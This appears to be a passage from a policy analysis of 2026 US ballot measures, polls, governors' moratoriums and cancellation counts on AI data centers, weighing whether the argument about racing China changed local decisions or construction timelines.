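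Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, names four Ohio cities, including Defiance and Sunbury, that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts. This limit still allows small computing sites, so it is aimed at the size of the new projects more than at data centers in general. Costello and Nissley (2026), in *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, also describe the results as restrictions on "huge" data centers.

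Ohioans also elected Sherrod Brown to the Senate, who had made data centers a central part of his campaign and called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers." People vote in a Senate race for many reasons, so the local measures are better evidence of what Ohioans think about data centers.

The score of 40 to 1 exaggerates how united the country is, because towns usually vote on data centers only when residents are already angry about them. The results are still good evidence that opponents could win where they forced a vote, often in places that also vote Republican.

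Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, attributes the ballot results to worries about electricity costs, local control and the pace of construction. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes anger over utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting these problems for years.

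Two days after the election, Eastman (2026) applied the race argument to the results in *Voters Pull the Plug on Big Tech's AI Data Center Boom*, writing on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, "China may have been the biggest winner November 3rd." That would be true only if the blocked projects weren't built elsewhere in America, and when a single town refuses, they probably are. The claim becomes more plausible as refusals accumulate, because each ban leaves developers with fewer places to build. But any benefit to China would then come from the combined effect of dozens of votes, which no single town can do much about.

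### Two towns that went the other way

The one exception on November 3 was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. Its voters rejected, by 325 to 105, an amendment to the town charter that would have required extra review of large industrial projects, although news headlines described the result as a vote for data centers. Under the amendment, the city would have had to get an independent technical review, hold at least one public hearing and explain its decision in writing.

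The amendment wouldn't have affected the data center that the Texas company Applied Digital was already building there. It would also have covered other large developments, and Mayor Blake Hankey said the requirements would have been "financially burdensome to a city our size." Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, suggests that this partly explains why Harwood voted differently from other towns that were deciding on bans and moratoriums.

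The amendment grew out of a dispute about secrecy. Hankey had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Applied Digital in July 2025. Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the campaign for the amendment, says residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began that September. A company executive told Fortune that its projects involve many town halls and one-on-one meetings, well beyond what the law requires (both accounts are in Rogelberg's *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'*, 2026). After the vote, the amendment's backers said a campaign against it had played a major role in its defeat (*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, Minot Daily News, 2026). That may be so, but three-quarters of voters opposed the amendment, and they had lived with the project for over a year.

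Clarksville, Arkansas, is a better example of a town that accepted a data center. On December 1, its voters let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center owned by Serverfarm (Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The council had approved the financing in July, and opponents then collected 425 signatures on each of two petitions to put it to a vote. Under the plan, the city leases the project to companies that make agreed payments instead of paying ordinary taxes.

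This wasn't a vote on whether to have a data center either, because construction had started earlier in the year. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) makes the same point about the bonds. But voters could easily have punished the developer, and most chose not to.

Two more votes are due in December. Hollis, Maine, will decide on the 8th whether to halt new data centers for 180 days. A week later Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on banning data centers that need 25 megawatts or more. A developer has already proposed one there, though it still needs the city's approval.

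### Halts ordered by governors

The argument that America must beat China applies better to a statewide halt than to a town's ban, because a developer blocked by one town can try a neighboring one. In 2026, Governors Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, and Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, both ordered statewide halts. Abbott's order matters more to total national construction, because Texas is one of the country's largest data center markets.

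Governor Janet Mills of Maine, a Democrat, vetoed a statewide moratorium in April. She accepted the case for a pause in general, but she objected that the bill made no exception for a data center planned at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, where the project had strong support. Jay is another place that wanted a data center, and Mills protected its choice much as people elsewhere wanted to protect their town's right to refuse one.

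### What the polls found

Opinion seems to have turned quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that 44 percent of Americans in a September 2025 poll said they would welcome a data center nearby. In 2026, Gallup found that 71 percent opposed building AI data centers in their area. The two polls probably used different wording, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the change.

A Bowling Green State University poll from October 2026 found the same percentage on a different question, with 71 percent of Ohioans favoring a temporary ban on building new data centers, according to Trapnell. Supporting a ban goes further than opposing a data center next door, because a ban would also stop construction in other people's towns.

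Some supporters of data centers thought that paying communities would make the projects more popular. Trump wrote on October 21 that companies that wanted their data centers to be popular should pay a "dividend" to communities or their residents. One of the first groups to promote the idea was the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which had also published the report behind many of the accusations about China.

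Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) describes a survey of 2,500 registered voters conducted in early to mid-October. Heatmap asked what single cash payment, if any, would persuade them to accept a data center nearby. More than half said that no amount was enough.

Among those willing to take the money, the median figure was around $10,000. The average was $146,000 because some people entered $999,999, the survey's maximum. Since less than half of the voters were willing to take the money at all, an offer of $10,000 would satisfy at most about one voter in four. A developer in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, offered residents $10,000 each, and some compared it to a bribe.

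Respondents gave up no real money by refusing, so more people might accept an actual check. The poll was also taken before Trump's post, so it tested the idea of a payment and not his endorsement of it. A sizable minority did name a price, despite Heatmap's headline that developers can't pay people enough.

Heatmap has also reported a 49-point swing against data centers. Such a swing normally measures the change in supporters minus opponents, so each person who changes sides counts twice. If about a quarter of the public switched from support to opposition, that would produce a swing of this size.

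These figures don't measure whether the argument about China changes anyone's mind. To test that, a pollster would have to read the argument to a randomly chosen half of the sample, then ask everyone the same question about a nearby data center. Among the local fights, Chandler comes closest to a test, but the appeal to national priorities there came from a well-known, unpopular messenger and was paired with a warning about preemption.

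### Which objections achieved the most

Complaints about electricity bills have probably achieved the most. They led seven large companies to promise at the White House to pay for their own power, and states such as Ohio to write special rates for large users. Even people who want to beat China can agree that a household shouldn't pay for a company's substation. But these complaints are more effective at changing a project's terms than at stopping it. The developer in Chandler lost even though it had agreed to pay for its power equipment.

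The loss of local control comes second. It turned Republican governors against the ten-year ban on state AI laws and helped mobilize people in Chandler. Some of the November measures now guarantee residents a vote on large projects. In Utah, anger over Stratos helped defeat two county commissioners, but their defeat didn't restore the power they had given away.

Residents often mention water first, and their objections to its use have changed designs more than decisions. Developers can respond with sealed cooling systems, small meters and caps, as they did in Chandler and, less convincingly, at Stratos. The objection is strongest when the developer's numbers are vague or keep changing.

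Distrust of the companies is harder to separate from the other complaints, because it affects whether people believe the answers to them. Weninger's story about the missing jobs in Chandler did more damage than a general dislike of technology companies could have, since anyone could compare the promise with the result. Distrust also helps explain why cash offers sound like bribes. Rogelberg reports that after the election, companies such as OpenAI were trying to rebrand their data centers and offering communities more benefits, which may not help much if people don't believe them.

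Secrecy has made people very angry, but objections to it have achieved the least by themselves. Harwood's mayor signed a nondisclosure agreement, the data center went ahead, and voters then rejected an amendment that would have required more openness. In Box Elder County, officials met privately about Stratos before telling the public, and the county's consent still stands. Boulder City's residents got an approval made without public comment thrown out, but they won because the government hadn't studied the data center's effects.

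## Whether the argument changed decisions or timelines

People made the race argument, or a similar one, in every dispute listed below, and they lost about as often as they won. The last column gives the decision-maker's written reasons, which are easier to check than motives.

| Case | Forum | Who used the argument | Who decided | Outcome | Does the written decision rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
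| West Virginia's data center law | Bill signing, the statute's findings | Governor Morrisey, legislators | Legislature and governor | Counties lost most of their power over large data centers | Yes |
| Stratos, Utah | Television, MIDA's board, county commission | O'Leary, military speakers, MIDA's director | MIDA and the county | Approved | Not in the county's legal defense |
| Boulder City, Nevada | Trump's permitting order, the developer's plan | White House, developer | Bureau of Land Management, then an appeals board | Approved, then thrown out | The bureau cited the order; the board ruled against it |
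| Campbell coal plant, Michigan | Energy Department report, speeches | Energy Secretary Wright | Wright, then a federal court | Plant still open; court rejected the first order | AI's demand for power, yes; a race, no |
| Southaven turbines, Mississippi | Federal court | Justice Department | Judge Brown | Lawsuit continues | No; she found security irrelevant |
| SB 1047, California | Letter to the bill's author | OpenAI | Governor Newsom | Vetoed | No |
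| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Congress | Senator Cruz and other supporters | Senate | Removed, 99 to 1 | The vote came with no written reasons |
| Order against state AI laws | The order itself | Trump | Trump | Agencies put pressure on states | Yes |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Letter, political campaign | OpenAI, Leading the Future | Governors Newsom and Hochul | Signed in weaker form | Both signed despite it |
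| Anthropic's training delay | Essays | Amodei | Anthropic | Six-week delay, no full pause | Yes, as a reason not to stop completely |
| Iver, England | Planning inquiry | Developers, about Frankfurt, not China | Planning minister | Approved; government later admitted an error | No |
| Chandler, Arizona | Planning commission, city council | Former senator Sinema | City council | Refused, 7 to 0 | No recorded reason mentions it |

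The decisions that rely on the argument came from people who were already making it. West Virginia's legislators wrote it into a statute, and Trump wrote it into an order. Its supporters also tried to persuade others, including a judge, a British minister and a city council, but none of them adopted it in writing.

Officials' written reasons may not show why they decided as they did. They pick reasons that will survive a lawsuit, so a commissioner who votes out of patriotism may still sign a resolution that mentions only parcels of land. These disputes also became news because somebody objected, and the argument may have worked better in places where nobody objected.

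### Why influence is hard to prove

Officials hear the race argument alongside other arguments for approving data centers. Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*, notes that the Trump administration promotes data centers as a measure of American strength, while companies promise communities jobs and economic growth. If a commissioner hears both arguments and votes yes, the vote doesn't show which one persuaded him.

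Property rights are another reason to approve a data center, and one that would hold even if China had none. When Box Elder County voted for Stratos, Commissioner Tyler Vincent said people "can do what they would like to do with their property," according to Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026).

Officials may also fear losing in court. Hood County, Texas, rejected a six-month moratorium on data centers after a state senator urged the attorney general to step in, and developers sued Chatham County, North Carolina, over a zoning decision, as Mural reports.

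Party loyalty also usually favors the same side as the race argument, at least among Republicans. The ten-year ban on state AI laws is a useful case because both loyalty to Trump and the race argument conflicted with the states' own authority. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ban to protect that authority.

The argument also applies equally to every state, so it is a poor explanation for why states decided differently. In May 2026, for example, New Hampshire's legislature defeated a bill similar to West Virginia's law.

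Better evidence would be an official who approved a project that hurt his own constituents in some way and gave competition with China as the reason. The closest case is the Bureau of Land Management's approval at Boulder City. The bureau had no local jobs or taxes to gain there, and it justified the approval with Trump's order. But a federal bureau follows a president's order whether or not it finds his reasons convincing, so the argument only had to persuade the White House.

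### How fast companies are building

Data on the largest sites might show whether the argument sped up construction. In *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, Cottier (2026) found that the record capacity of a single data center has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in Memphis in August 2024. Hoplamazian reported in *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers* that Cottier, asked about Trump's executive orders, said construction might have slowed without them, but "there isn't a clear acceleration or anything."

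The underlying figures from Epoch AI, where Cottier works, allow a rough comparison of capacity growth before and after the July 2025 permitting order. They give capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

| Date | Largest site | Capacity in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
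| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 |

The record tripled in the ten months before the order and grew about 2.5 times in the eleven months after it, a slower pace. Extending the second period by five weeks to include Colossus 2 raises its growth to 3.7 times, close to the earlier pace. Because one site changes the result this much, the figures support little more than the conclusion that growth did not clearly accelerate.

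It is also too early to judge the order by this measure. The largest sites take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and work on Prometheus and Colossus 2 began before Trump signed the order. Sites that had the order's help from the start would mostly open in 2027 or later. Epoch AI projected in June that no site would surpass Colossus 2 until October 2027. If that is right, the gap may only reflect when a few giant campuses are ready, though people will probably blame local opposition.

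The seven-month figure overstates how fast companies are adding power, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, which is the better measure for a dispute about power plants or the grid.

Ben Schifman of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Hoplamazian that his sense was "there has not been a major change, if any change at all" in data center permitting overall. He considers local zoning, state and city permits, grid connection and supplies bigger constraints than federal permits. This is an expert's impression rather than a count of permits, and some federal permits may still have become faster, as the Army Corps of Engineers' wetland permits probably have. Even Staci Pies, a lobbyist for the industry trade group INCOMPAS, said faster permitting doesn't address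 builders' main hurdle, which in her view is reaching a bargain with the community.

American data center capacity under construction fell from 6.35 to 5.99 gigawatts in 2025, according to figures from the real estate firm CBRE cited in Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. That total probably leaves out a lot, because Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, count more than 5 gigawatts under construction by the two largest cloud companies alone. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data center forecasts and so has a reason to disparage other people's.

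### How long each step takes

Brad Smith told the Senate in 2025 that Microsoft typically got its state and local permits in six to nine months. Estimates of grid delays are much longer. Hoplamazian puts the delay at up to six or seven years. According to S&P Global, the chief executive of the utility NextEra spoke of five to seven years in some areas. Knuhtsen and colleagues give seven to ten years for several metropolitan areas. The equipment figures below are also theirs, and the construction time is from Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

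| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| State and local permits | 6 to 9 months, and longer if people fight them |
| Grid connection | 5 to 10 years in the most crowded areas |
| Electrical equipment | More than a year for most critical items; 3 to 5 years for one transformer part |
| Construction | 12 to 18 months |

Many of these steps overlap, so the opening date depends on the slowest one. If a site gets its permits in nine months and its grid connection in five years, halving the permit time does not make it open any sooner. This is the main weakness of using the race argument to justify skipping a hearing.

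The weakness is smaller when a company brings its own power plant. The company doesn't have to wait for the grid, so an air permit or a gas pipeline can become the last thing delaying the site. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe this happening to Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The state postponed its review of the gas turbines by three months after receiving about 7,155 comments and learning that the applicant meant to change its plans. Oracle then replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which still needed gas. The State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators, who lacked a historic preservation clearance, opened a full review of the route.

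Oracle told investors in June 2026 that its customer would get the campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029. If they are right, permits, the pipeline and organized opposition will have delayed a well-funded project by about two years, so the claim that objections cause serious delay is sometimes true. But Trump's orders didn't prevent the delay, and two of the bodies that held up the project belong to the state.

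### How many projects opponents have stopped

Three groups publish counts of data center projects affected by local opposition, but they measure different things. Heatmap searches press accounts, public records and announcements for projects canceled after local opposition (*Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026*, 2026). Data Center Watch, part of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts delayed projects as well as blocked ones, so its totals include data centers that may still open. Relae, a climate company, counts projects stopped by community opposition.

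The 2025 figures below come from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) and Fortune (2026). The 2026 figures come from Heatmap, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Period | Counted by | What it counts | Projects | Size |
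|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Heatmap | Canceled | At least 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Heatmap | Canceled | At least 20 | 3.5 gigawatts, $41.7 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
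| July to September 2026 | Relae | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

Adding these rows together would double-count projects, because the groups often count the same ones. The trend is clearer within a single count. Heatmap found two cancellations in 2023 and six in 2024, and opposition has stopped many more projects since then. Relae's 16 is up from seven in the same months of 2025, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026).

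Part of the increase is due to the building boom, since more proposals give people more to oppose. Reason cites an estimate by the American Edge Project, a tech advocacy group, of 2,788 data centers in development. Twenty cancellations in a quarter are less than 1 percent of that total.

Local governments stopped 11 of Relae's 16 projects, seven by refusing them and four by banning data centers through zoning. The developers withdrew the other five, and withdrawals are harder to interpret. The largest project on Heatmap's list for early 2026 was Project Jarvis, a one-gigawatt data center in Florida. It lost a planning board vote in October 2025, but the developers withdrew it only in February, after Governor Ron DeSantis had proposed regulating AI. Neighbors and the governor may both have contributed to the withdrawal.

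A canceled project may also reappear elsewhere. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers increasingly withdraw before a vote, so that other counties have no refusal to cite, and then move to a friendlier place or file a new design. They add that most canceled projects were early proposals with no equipment on order and no grid agreement, and that many of these would never have opened anyway. Over the six months to June 2026, they changed their year-end forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by only about 1 percent.

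Their conclusion was reasonable for 2026 but may not hold for later years. They dismissed the moratoriums passed by that spring because those covered places with few or no data centers. New York's statewide halt and the November bans in Ohio came later, as did any effect on projects that would have opened in 2028.

### Do half of contested projects fail?

Hoplamazian writes that a project facing local opposition has "roughly a 50% chance of being canceled," but names no source. Other figures are lower. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* cites an earlier Heatmap estimate that up to 40 percent of contested projects were at risk. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* reports that nearly 100 projects met some opposition in 2025 and at least 25 of them, about one in four, failed.

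All three could be right. Many of the projects that people opposed in 2025 were still undecided at the end of the year, and some will have failed since. The share also depends on what counts as opposition, since a project that drew one letter of complaint is more likely to survive than one that faced a lawsuit and a crowded hearing. Data Center Watch found that its 45 projects made up more than half of the large ones it began tracking that quarter, but that share also depends on which projects were counted, and a group that looks for opposition probably finds disputed projects more easily than quiet ones.

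Even a reliable 50 percent figure wouldn't show that opposition doubles or triples a project's chance of failing. That would require knowing the failure rate of similar projects that nobody opposed, which could also be high because speculative projects often fail.

### What a one-year delay costs

For illustration, the last column shows how long America would need to add the missing capacity if it added data center capacity at a steady 10 gigawatts a year and no other project replaced a delayed one. SynMax, which sells data on energy projects, thought roughly 10 gigawatts was likely in 2026, although developers had announced more than 30.

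| What happens | Missing after a year | Share of the year's additions | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Boulder City data center opens a year late | 0.167 gigawatts | 1.7% | 6 days |
| A one-gigawatt site opens a year late | 1 gigawatt | 10% | 5 weeks |
| A state with a fifth of all new capacity adds none for a year | 2 gigawatts | 20% | 10 weeks |
| The whole country adds none for a year | 10 gigawatts | 100% | 1 year |

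Five weeks is about a fifth of a six-month lead over China, the low end of Amodei's range, so a gigawatt site isn't trivial. But few local disputes involve a site that large. Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected only five sites to reach a gigawatt in 2026. The example also exaggerates the loss, because a lead depends on algorithms and talent as well as capacity. The owner of a delayed site can also install its chips elsewhere if it has power there. Energy Secretary Chris Wright himself said that data centers "can be almost anywhere" and that the challenge was which communities should host them.

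A general halt would reduce the American lead far more. If computing capacity decided the race and China kept building, a year without new capacity would erase a lead of six to twelve months. If the halt stopped only new construction, sites already under way would keep opening, and most of the gap would appear 12 to 18 months later. Lawmakers would have that long to change their minds before the country lost much.

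The average also doesn't show when one site is far ahead of the rest. Losing Prometheus in May 2026 would hardly have mattered, because Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass it within a month. Colossus 2 had a bigger lead. Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July and that the next site, Prometheus, would reach about 1 million in October. Without Colossus 2, America would therefore have waited at least three months longer for a site of that size. Of the local disputes, the claim about lost time is most plausible for Southaven, whose turbines power Colossus 2. Even there, most of the plant would have to shut down to cause such a delay.

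Many small refusals could also add up to something like a halt. Heatmap counted 3.5 gigawatts as canceled in early 2026. That equals about a third of a year's additions in the example, assuming that developers would have built everything they canceled. Knuhtsen and colleagues count more than 1,000 gigawatts that large users have asked to connect to the American grid. The cancellations are only about a third of 1 percent of that total, but it includes a huge number of projects that nobody will build.

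If a fifth of the canceled capacity would otherwise have opened, and cancellations continued at the same rate, the country would lose 2.8 gigawatts a year, or about 15 weeks of construction. The loss would be smaller if developers moved projects to counties with less opposition.
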